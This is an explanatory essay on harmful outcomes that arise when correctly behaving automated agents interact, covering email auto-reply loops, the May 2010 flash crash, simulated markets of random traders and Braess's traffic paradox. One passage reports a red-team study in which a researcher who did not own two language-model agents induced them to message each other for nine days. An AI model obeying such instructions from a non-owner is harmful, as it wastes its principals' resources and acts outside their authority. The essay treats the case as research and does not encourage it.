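# Collective failures of automated agents that do not learn

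## What is an emergent failure, and what does it mean for agents not to learn?

A collective failure of automated agents is a harmful outcome that several programs or machines produce together, although each one follows its own rule correctly. Two email auto-responders can produce one. Suppose Anna writes to Ben to say she is leaving for a week, then switches on a program that answers every incoming message with an away notice. Ben is already on holiday and has the same program running. His program replies to Anna's note, hers replies to his, and the exchange continues until one of them returns and turns off the program or a mailbox fills up.

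Engineers call this a mail loop. In *Automatic mail answerers*, ddb (1985) described almost exactly this sequence to a Unix discussion group. Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, told other users of the mailing-list program Mailman about a worse case on a university server. A subscriber's copy of Outlook sent two away notices for every message it received. Mailman could not interpret them and returned an error message for each, so two notices became four, and four became eight. At that rate, the tenth round alone brings 1,024 notices. Mail loops are mostly a nuisance, but Microsoft's *mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in exchange 2010* warns that they can cause denial of service, where a mail system stops working for everyone.

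None of the programs in the mail loop learned anything, so the loop is a convenient example for defining some terms. An agent is a program or machine that observes something and chooses actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for Australia's industry department, count chess engines and rule-based automation as agents, as well as language models. Anna's responder observes her inbox and can either send a notice or do nothing. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and the responder's policy is to reply to everything. The interaction structure is who affects whom, through which shared resource, in what order, with what delay and under what rules. Here each program's output becomes the other's next input, delivery takes seconds, and nothing limits the number of replies. If a person were answering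 Ben's mail instead of a program, the same policy would do no harm.

### A test for the group and a test for each member

An emergent failure is a harmful group outcome that occurs although each agent meets its own specification when judged alone. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the idea into a formula. They treat a specification F as a test that returns true or false for a given behaviour. They write π₁ for the policy of the first agent, π₂ for the second and so on, and π for all the policies running together. A property is emergent when

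F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

The left-hand side is the result for the whole group. The sign ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent passes the test alone. For the mail loop, let F be the requirement that traffic dies down after any message. Anna's and Ben's responders each pass when their correspondents are people, so the right-hand side is true. When the two responders are connected to each other, the left-hand side is false.

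The inequality also covers cases where an agent fails alone but the group passes. For example, a responder that sends every notice twice breaks a one-notice rule on its own, but passes when combined with a filter that deletes duplicates. Only the harmful case, in which every agent passes alone but the group fails, matters for this subject.

The formula is weak because it applies the same test to the part and to the whole. Rushby's slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* include an observation by the engineers Black and Koopman that a self-driving car must avoid collisions, but "collision" has no meaning for its brakes, so we cannot ask whether the brakes alone satisfy that requirement. Altmann and colleagues' fuller account avoids this problem by using separate specifications. A designer has a global specification in mind, cannot give it to any single agent, and so writes a local specification for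 each one. Emergence occurs when every local specification holds and the intended global one does not. On their account, designers approximate twice, first when they split the global goal into local ones and again when they build policies to meet the local goals, so even perfect policies cannot repair a bad split.

Rushby describes two ways careful engineers can miss a bad split. First, they may never have thought of a requirement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which moderation bots on a social network each increase engagement or filter unwanted content, as instructed, but together shift users' political views. No bot's specification included a requirement to leave those views alone. Second, the engineers may have missed an interaction. They verify that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C deliver another, but never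 check how C affects the way A and B interact.

Some definitions are stricter. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call a group's behaviour emergent only if nobody could deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the single components. The mail loop probably would not qualify, since anyone who reads the two rules together can predict it. Rushby suspects that emergence in this stricter sense mostly reflects the limits of current theories, and that an effect no longer counts as emergent once someone explains it. The formula has no condition about surprise, which makes it more useful here, because whether a failure needs learning has little to do with whether anybody foresaw it.

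### Faults and attacks

A component fault is simpler than an emergent failure. One part breaks its own specification, and would do so whatever other parts it interacted with. Real incidents often involve both. The GNU Mailman bug report *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply* describes someone who came back from holiday to 3,500 automatic notices, each a response to her own away message. The report also mentions a misconfigured mail server, so the interaction may not have been the only cause.

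The boundary between an emergent failure and a fault in one program also moves over time. In 2004 the internet's standards body published rules for automatic replies, *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), which forbid responders to answer every message blindly. A responder should ignore mail labelled as an automatic reply, and should wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same notice to the same person again. Eighteen years later an away responder at RIPE, a European internet organisation, answered its own notice when a mailing list sent it back. González Berdasco (2022), in *Autoresponders*, reports that one list received 477 copies and goes through the ways in which the program did not follow Moore's recommendations. Such a loop could be an emergent failure in 1985, but by 2022 it was a fault in one program, because the published rules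 covered it.

The mail standard prevents loops with rules for individual responders. This complicates the argument by Reid and colleagues that multi-agent failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, and that governance therefore has to target the whole system. But people had to study responders in pairs before they could write those rules.

In an attack, by contrast, a person intends the harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own chat accounts and invited researchers to cause trouble. One researcher, who did not own the agents, told two of them to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The exchange had the same structure as the mail loop, but the researcher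 set it up on purpose. The team got the idea from an earlier incident that had looked like an accidental loop until it emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Without a record of who sent each message, it is easy to mistake an attack for an accident, or the reverse.

### Three kinds of agent

A fixed-rule agent, such as the away responder, follows a policy that people wrote and that does not change while the agent runs. A planner also counts as an agent that does not learn, because it computes its actions from a model of the task without training, as a route finder does from a map. The route changes when the map changes, but the method for finding it stays the same. A program that picks its replies at random is unpredictable, but it does not learn as long as the probabilities stay fixed.

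A frozen policy is one that does not change in use after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and consider it the norm for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, then competed with its policy frozen. AlphaGo's policy also stayed fixed after training.

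A learning agent changes its policy in response to experience while it interacts with others. Behdin and colleagues, who would like to see more such agents, cite the ride-hailing company Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which began in 2021 to update itself from the outcomes of its own matches. They also cite Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its makers retrain it on users' reactions and release new versions in cycles of one and a half to two hours, but its policy does not change between releases. Such a system learns over a week but not over the few minutes a market crash can take, so whether it counts as a learning agent depends on the length of the interaction being considered.

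From here on, an agent "does not learn" if its policy stays the same during the interaction. "No learning at all" also requires that the policy did not come from training. The away responder meets both conditions, while AlphaGo in a match meets only the first because its policy came from training.

This has to be a convention because the mathematics does not settle the matter. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from its history, everything it has done and observed, to probabilities over its next action. They define learning as switching between simpler agents as the history grows, then prove that any agent can be described as such a switcher in infinitely many ways. For example, ddb's 1985 remedy was to have the responder keep a list of the people it has answered and write to each only once. One can describe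 that program as a single unchanging rule, "reply if the sender is not on the list", or as a program that starts with the rule "reply to Ben" and switches to "ignore Ben" after answering him.

We therefore have to choose how to classify stored information. In this report, stored facts that a fixed rule looks up, such as who has already received a notice, count as part of what the agent observes. Stored numbers count as part of the policy if feedback adjusts them and they determine which action ranks highest. Under these definitions, the responder with a list has a memory but does not learn.

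Language models are hard to classify as agents that learn or agents that do not. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, usually stay the same in use, so its policy is frozen. But its behaviour changes with its prompt and memory, and Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that every message from another model alters the context in which the receiver works out its next step. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could even rewrite their own instruction files. This in-context adaptation is a borderline case that needs its own name.

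### Swapping the agents

The substitution test is the direct way to find out whether a failure needs learning. An experimenter records a failure among learning agents, then puts non-learning agents into the same environment and checks whether the failure recurs. Replacing the learners with frozen copies of themselves removes learning during the interaction. Replacing the frozen copies with hand-written rules or planners also removes the influence of training. Altmann and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, between planners and separately trained networks.

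If a failure persists after fixed-rule agents replace the learning agents, it does not require learning. If it disappears, we can conclude only that this particular rule avoids it, since another fixed rule might still fail. The replacement must also leave everything else unchanged. For example, a planner with a complete map may avoid a jam because of the map, and a learner with the same map might have avoided it too.

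"How much comes from learning" can refer to whether the failure occurs at all, how often it occurs, or how bad it gets, and the answers can differ. For example, two ordinary responders in a loop keep one message in circulation, while Evermann's pair doubled the number of messages each round. A yes-or-no test for looping would not distinguish these cases.

Suppose robots have to cross between two rooms, and an experimenter varies both the robots and the building. The numbers below, which are invented, show how many runs in 100 end in a jam.

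| | Two doors | One door |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule robots | 0 | 40 |
| Learning robots | 10 | 90 |

The worst cell, with learning robots and a single door, has 90 jams. Replacing the learning robots with fixed ones removes 50, and adding a second door instead removes 80. Attributing 50 jams to learning and 80 to the building would therefore account for 130 jams when there were only 90. Relative to the best cell, learning alone adds 10 jams and the single door alone adds 40. The other 40 appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either cause alone. If the worst cell had 50 jams, the two effects would add up.

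Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate what fraction of a disease is attributable to each exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can sum to more than 100%, and instead assigns weights to combinations of causes so that the weights sum to 100%. For the robots, this would attribute 10 jams to learning alone, 40 to the door alone and 40 to the two together, assuming that learning never prevents a jam that the door would have caused.

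Even a careful substitution test can miss failures that learning helped cause, if failures would have been just as common without it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins's distinction between excess cases, which would not have happened without the exposure, and etiologic cases, which the exposure helped cause. If learning robots jammed because each had learned to expect the other to give way, and fixed robots jammed just as often because both took the shortest path, the test would correctly show no excess. But learning would still have caused the learning robots' jams, and only a record of how each run went wrong would show this.

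## How did fixed trading rules contribute to flash crashes?

A flash crash is a steep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes. Small ones are common. *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2014) cites a count of 18,520 sudden price swings in single securities between 2006 and 2012. On 6 May 2010, a crash spread across most of the American market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value was briefly lost, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

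The largest seller on 6 May 2010 was a program that followed a rule short enough to state in one sentence. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months reconstructing the day's events. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they released their joint findings on 30 September 2010.

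### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A trader who buys one gains or loses money as the index moves, without owning any shares. In May 2010 each contract represented about $50,000 of stock. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) matches E-Mini orders electronically in a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A large sale uses up the highest offers to buy, then the next highest, so the price drops further when few offers are waiting.

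By early afternoon, worries about European debt had already made prices volatile and buyers scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

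*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of what happened next. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a minute and rarely hold a position for long. Some investors who meant to keep their contracts also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-Minis while selling shares or S&P 500 index funds, which carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

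The high-frequency traders then began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. By the regulators' count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. CFTC economists called this "hot potato" volume.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would move the E-Mini by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini soon began to recover.

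Many individual shares kept falling. CME Group, the exchange's parent company, noted that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, when E-Mini prices were already rising. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its trading in Accenture, and orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-Mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

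### How volume sped up the seller

A seller who trades a fixed share of market volume treats volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb. This usually makes sense, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But when intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though nobody new wants to hold them. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports a speech in which Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, said that high volume in volatile markets is not a reliable sign that large orders will find buyers.

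A small model shows how this affects the 9% rule. Suppose everyone else trades B contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If V is total volume and t is the minute, then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

Each minute, the program sells contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's volume. If B and the starting volume are both 10,000, it sells the following numbers of contracts.

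| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,055 | keeps growing |

If every buyer keeps the contract, the program's own trades barely affect its pace. If each contract changes hands six times, the program sells about twice as fast. If each changes hands more than roughly eleven times, 0.09 × k exceeds 1 and sales grow until the order runs out or something else stops them. This is amplifying feedback, in which the effect of an action prompts more of the same action, and it has the same form as the doubling in Evermann's mail loop.

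The actual trading figures are consistent with this loop, although they do not isolate its effect. Kirilenko and colleagues' data show that about 5,900 E-Mini contracts traded each minute over the three days before 6 May. At that volume, the 9% rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to complete the order. On 6 May, the program sold an average of about 2,700 a minute until the pause. Part of the difference came from heavy trading that had begun before the program started. In his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle, who co-wrote *The Flash Crash*, argues that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price.

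The program did what its owner set it to do. Paddrik and colleagues note that people had sold this way before without any known harm. That makes the crash a good candidate for an emergent failure, if the sale and the intermediaries' reactions to it were the cause.

### The dispute over the cause

Two weeks after the crash, Duffy (2010) presented the exchange's position to the Senate banking committee. He said that CME's markets had functioned properly and that traders had exchanged 5.7 million June E-Mini contracts on the day of the crash. The entire 75,000-contract order was about 1.3% of that volume, which makes it look too small to bring down a market.

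Kirilenko and colleagues' data suggest that the sell order should be compared with the number of contracts intermediaries held, rather than with trading volume. They had records of every E-Mini trade over four days, including the buying and selling accounts, of which there were more than 15,000. They classed accounts that traded all day but kept their holdings small as intermediaries, and labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the sell order. While prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders had to buy the difference, and the price had to fall far enough to attract them.

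Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the intermediaries traded differently during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20, and checked whether the relationship on 6 May differed from that on the earlier days. The relationship for high-frequency traders did not change significantly as prices fell. On all four days, these traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, often just before the price moved. On the three normal days, for instance, they accounted for 55% of aggressive selling just before the best offer to buy dropped, compared with 34% of aggressive selling overall. Shortly before the five-second pause on 6 May, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further.

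So the high-frequency traders' usual behaviour was apparently enough to make the fall worse once a large seller arrived and buyers were scarce. Kyle adds that these traders held too little to have caused or prevented the crash. But the paper is not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The authors also say that their comparison of holdings and prices does not establish cause, since each affects the other.

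Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex sells market data, told Euromoney that the sell program did not cause the crash. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund company's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, which used up the offers to buy at all ten visible price levels. He said the sudden repricing of related shares and funds then produced more data than trading systems could process. Nanex also argued that the fund company's program never sold at whatever price was available, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's orders and found that half were market orders, which do. Their finding weakens Nanex's defence of the program, though it does not rule out the 3,000-contract sale as a further cause.

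Menkveld and Yueshen also disputed the regulators' account. According to McGroarty (2019), they argued that arbitrage between the E-Mini and other markets broke down, so sellers lost buyers they had been reaching indirectly. In this explanation, the connection between markets mattered more than the size of the order. It is compatible with the volume loop, since a seller that ignores price keeps selling after the arbitrageurs leave.

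In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based near London, with spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program kept sell orders worth some $170 million to $200 million just above the market price on 6 May 2010 and moved them as the price moved. He cancelled them at about 2:40, five minutes before the pause. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash. They could have made buyers withdraw, leaving fewer to buy what the fund company's program was selling. If they did contribute, the crash was partly an attack.

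The day after the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That still seems right. The best-supported causes are a large seller that ignored price, intermediaries with little capacity to hold contracts, and a market already short of buyers. How much each contributed is uncertain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

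### Did any of the programs adapt?

The sell program was almost certainly a fixed-rule agent that did not learn. Its orders grew with trading volume, but volume was an input to its rule, and the percentage stayed at 9%. The rule fits CME Group's description, in a paper on automated trading, of an algorithm as any pre-defined step-by-step process.

Much less is known about the other programs, because trading firms keep them secret. The high-frequency traders' steady pattern fits with fixed rules but is only limited evidence for them. The test looked at 16 accounts together, and a program could adjust many of its settings without changing how the group's holdings moved with prices.

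The market makers' pattern did change during the crash, but this is not good evidence of learning either, because a fixed rule can include a threshold. In the description of the crash that Paddrik and colleagues (2014) use to set up a simulation, automated traders begin to withdraw when the price is 24 ticks (the smallest possible price moves) below its recent average. Longer-term traders withdraw when it is 70 ticks from its level at the start of the day. A market of such traders would look very different in a crash, even though no trader's policy had changed. The account records also do not show whether a person or a program was making the decisions.

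The records do not show where the rules came from. Some firms may have used past data to tune their programs before 6 May. The fixed rules in those programs would then have come partly from training, even if the programs learned nothing that afternoon.

### Forced selling in 1987 and 2025

Sales more often prompt further selling by lowering prices than by raising volume. In the 1980s many pension funds bought portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses on shares. Its formula required selling stock index futures as prices fell, and selling more as they fell further. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady traced much of the selling to a small number of institutions, including several that followed such formulas. Although people often carried out the orders by hand, the rule that generated them was fixed.

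The economist Richard Roll objected that share prices crashed around the world that month, including in countries where computerised trading was rare. His evidence makes it hard to treat portfolio insurance as the sole cause, but it counts less against the claim that portfolio insurance made the American fall faster or deeper.

In the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, the exchanges' own rules forced many of the sales. Traders on these exchanges often borrow to take positions larger than the money they deposit. If losses use up too much of the deposit, the exchange's software closes the position. For example, three traders might have borrowed to buy a coin at $100, and the exchange will sell their positions at $95, $92 and $89. Each forced sale lowers the price by $3. If bad news lowers the price to $96, there are no forced sales, but if it lowers the price to $95, the first sale triggers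 the second, the second triggers the third, and the price ends at $86.

After President Trump threatened a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods on 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within about a day, the largest such total that the data company CoinGlass had recorded. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions on the other side of the market to cover losses that exceeded the losing traders' deposits. The exchanges, rather than the traders, were following the fixed rule, so the cascade could have occurred among traders of any kind, including people who had stopped watching their screens.

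Some sudden swings are harder to explain. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell sharply and recovered within about 12 minutes. Staff from several American agencies reconstructed the trading in a 2015 report but found no single cause.

The brokerage Knight Capital's losses in 2012 were a different kind of failure because they came from a fault in one firm's software. On 1 August, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new software's settings switched on by accident. The function kept sending orders to buy and sell shares without registering that earlier orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. Other firms' programs traded with Knight's and may have affected the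 size of the loss, but Knight's software violated its specification from the start.

### Markets full of random traders

A substitution test is possible only in a simulated crash, where a researcher can choose how every trader behaves. The simplest choice is the zero-intelligence trader, which places orders by a simple random rule, without forecasting or adapting.

In 1993, the economists Gode and Sunder introduced simulated traders that place orders at random. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the two types Gode and Sunder used. Unconstrained traders could place any order within fixed limits, while constrained traders could not place an order that would lose them money immediately. For example, a constrained buyer who valued an item at $10 could bid any amount up to $10, and a constrained seller whose cost was $6 could ask for any amount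 from $6 upwards.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that a market achieves. Markets of constrained traders came close to 100%, in large part because the auction always matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price. Buyers who valued the item most therefore tended to trade with the sellers whose costs were lowest, although no trader was looking for a good deal. In Balch and colleagues' summary, the efficiency arises from the market's structure and not from its participants' intelligence.

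If market rules can produce good outcomes from random orders, they might produce crashes from them too. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*, give another reason to use traders who place orders at random. They discuss a European economic model in which households and firms learn, and point out that nobody can tell whether learning or interaction produced its results. A different learning method might also have led to a different outcome. Random traders don't learn, so learning can't explain the results of a model that uses them.

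*Adding to the Regulator's Toolbox* (Tivnan, Koehler and colleagues, 2011) compares two versions of a simulated order book. In the first, all orders arrived at random. In the second, trades by learning agents replaced the random trades. These agents bought or sold when news exceeded a personal threshold, which they adjusted according to how well they had done. The two versions produced very similar numerical results. This supports the idea that the order book matters more than learning does, but only for ordinary price movements, since the comparison did not cover crashes. The standing offers in the book also remained random in both versions, which would tend to make the results alike.

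### Three simulated crashes

*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) presents a simulated market of zero-intelligence traders, built to test explanations of the 2010 crash. In a companion paper, Hayes and colleagues describe the trader types, which they based on the regulators' report and on Kirilenko and colleagues' data.

| Trader type | Number | Average time between orders | Position limit (contracts) | Share of volume |
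|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | none | 9% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | none | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |

The simulation scaled this population down to one thirty-second of its size. Traders of each type drew the size and price of their orders from probability distributions fitted to real trading. The high-frequency traders were slightly less random, because they became more likely to buy when the order book contained more offers to buy than to sell, and more likely to sell when it contained more offers to sell. None of the traders learned, since they didn't keep track of profits or switch strategy.

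Paddrik and colleagues' experiments with this market suggest that a large automatic seller can crash a market of traders that do not learn. They report that their experiments confirmed the leading hypothesis about the crash, the regulators' account of the large sell program, but "confirmed" is too strong, as comparison with the other models shows.

In another experiment with the model, Hayes and colleagues kept the traders and outside shocks the same but required every order to stay in the book for a minimum time, which they varied from zero to 1.25 seconds. Over most of that range, prices became steadily less volatile as the minimum rose, so changing only how the agents interacted made the market calmer. They acknowledge that real traders would probably change their behaviour in response to such a rule.

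*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market in which crashes arise without a large seller. The model has 10,000 slow traders and 100 high-frequency ones. The researchers ran it 50 times, each time for 1,200 trading sessions that each represented one minute. They defined a flash crash as a price drop of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes. The market averaged 8.8 crashes per run with both groups present and had none with only the slow traders.

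The high-frequency traders in this model do not learn. Each has a fixed threshold and trades only if the latest price change exceeds it. An active trader chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to buy or sell, and places an order close to the best price in the book. Jacob Leal and colleagues explain that these random choices can contribute to a crash because they can easily match when only a few high-frequency traders are active. Four traders will all choose to sell one time in 16, while 20 traders will do so about once in a million. If the high-frequency traders are mostly selling, the slow traders are mostly buying, and the gap between buying and selling prices is wide, the market price can plunge.

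The slow traders, however, do adapt. Each chooses between a chartist strategy, which follows recent price movements, and a fundamentalist one, which buys when the price is below the asset's underlying value and sells when it is above. After every session the trader works out what each strategy earned. If π(c) is the chartist profit and π(f) the fundamentalist profit, the probability of using the chartist strategy next is

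e^π(c) / (e^π(c) + e^π(f))

with the model's standard settings. Equal profits give a probability of 50%, and a chartist lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Because past profits adjust these probabilities, the slow traders count as learning agents of a very simple kind under the convention adopted earlier.

Jacob Leal and colleagues attribute one of the three conditions for a crash, the slow traders' crowding on the buying side, to those traders' habit of switching strategies according to profit. Removing the high-frequency traders shows that the crashes depend on them, but the slow traders adapted in both versions, so the comparison does not show whether crashes would occur without adaptation. Testing that would require keeping the high-frequency traders and holding the slow traders' strategies fixed.

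The researchers varied how long the high-frequency traders' unfilled orders stayed in the order book. When orders stayed for 20 sessions instead of one, crashes fell from 8.8 to 1.0 per run, but their average length rose from 14 minutes to 24. Traders that cancel quickly leave the book thin, which makes a crash more likely, but they also remove orders at outdated prices sooner, which helps the market recover. Changing this one fixed setting therefore changed the number of crashes almost ninefold, while the slow traders' learning rule stayed the same.

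In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) modelled traders that do not adapt. They took the trader types from Paddrik and colleagues' 2012 model, partly because it left out strategic choice, and included several assets, each with its own order book. They added investment funds that had borrowed to buy these assets. The funds do nothing until a bank makes a margin call, a demand that a fund reduce its borrowing relative to its own money.

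For example, a fund with $100 of its own that borrows $300 can buy $400 of assets, and its leverage is 300 ÷ 100 = 3. If prices fall by 10%, its assets are worth $360. It still owes $300, so its own money has shrunk to $60 and its leverage has risen to 5. To return to a leverage of 3, it would have to sell $120 of assets, a third of its portfolio, even if the sale had no effect on prices. In the simulation, the sale lowers prices, and other funds that own the same assets may then receive margin calls too.

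Much like the 2010 program, each fund places sell orders up to a fixed percentage of the previous minute's volume and accepts whatever price is available. Paulin and colleagues add an outside seller and observe how far the distress spreads. They found that the risk to the whole system depended strongly on how the traders behaved, how funds managed their borrowing, and which funds owned which assets. To the researchers' surprise, crowding into similar portfolios sometimes made the system more stable. Distress could spread from one asset to another without any fund or trader learning anything.

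### What a simulated crash can prove

A crash in a simulation shows that the simulated conditions are sufficient to cause one. If traders with fixed rules crash a reasonably realistic simulated market, then flash crashes as a class do not require learning. The models based on Paddrik and colleagues' traders support that conclusion, but Jacob Leal and colleagues' model does not, at least until someone runs it without the switching.

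The simulations are much weaker evidence about what happened on 6 May 2010. Paddrik and colleagues modelled their traders on descriptions of that day, so their model was likely to resemble it. More importantly, Jacob Leal and colleagues produced flash crashes without any large sell order. Both models also reproduce statistical features of real markets, such as the clustering of volatile periods. If two different mechanisms can produce similar crashes, we cannot tell from a simulated crash which mechanism caused the real one.

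A better test of a model is whether it reveals something about crashes that was not built into it. In 2014, Paddrik and colleagues tried a version of this test. They looked for warning signs in the order book of a simulated market of zero-intelligence traders, then checked the best ones against real data. The signs appeared about a minute before the 2010 crash and before a smaller crash in crude oil futures on 17 September 2012. This is some evidence that real order books become fragile in the same way as simulated ones, but two crashes are a small sample, and the researchers already knew a great deal about one of them.

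## Why can good directions for each driver make traffic worse for all?

The program that sold futures in May 2010 ignored the price, so its rule was arguably a poor one. A navigation app follows a better rule, which is to find its user's quickest route from a map and current travel times. Even if the app does this without error, traffic as a whole can get slower.

The route finder is a planner and does not learn, although commercial apps also predict travel times with models trained on past data.

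In selfish routing, every driver takes the quickest route available and ignores the delay this causes others. Traffic settles once nobody can save time by changing route. Every route in use between two places then takes the same time, and no unused route is quicker. This is called a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952. It is a kind of Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium does not require drivers who are selfish or human. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, note that it also arises when a computer network sends each user's data along the path with the shortest delay.

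### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every trip longer. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, with the wide road from Start to B and the narrow one from B to End.

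The two routes are equally good, so the drivers split evenly. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A to B to End in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves almost 25. Other drivers follow, and both narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 use the link, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A single driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes, 40 on a crowded narrow road and 45 on a wide one.

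Drivers do not have to learn anything for this to happen. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, which is less than the 45 minutes the alternative takes. An app that had a map but no information about other drivers would therefore choose a narrow road for both halves of the trip. If every driver used such an app, trips would take 80 minutes from the morning the link opened.

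Traffic has improved in some cities after a road was closed or removed. Traffic around central Seoul sped up when the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion in midtown Manhattan eased when 42nd Street closed for Earth Day in 1990. These cases fit Braess's reasoning, but they are weak evidence for it, since some drivers may have cancelled their trips.

### The price of anarchy

To measure how much time selfish routing wastes, researchers compare it with what a controller who directed every car could achieve. The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

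In Braess's network, the best plan sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The average trip then takes 64.7 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24. But the 500 on the link arrive in 45 minutes while everyone else needs 67.5, so the others would switch to the link if they could choose.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is never more than 4/3 when the delay on every road grows linearly with traffic, however large or complicated the network. Braess's example reaches this limit if the wide roads take 40 minutes instead of 45, because the best average is then 60 minutes and the equilibrium is still 80.

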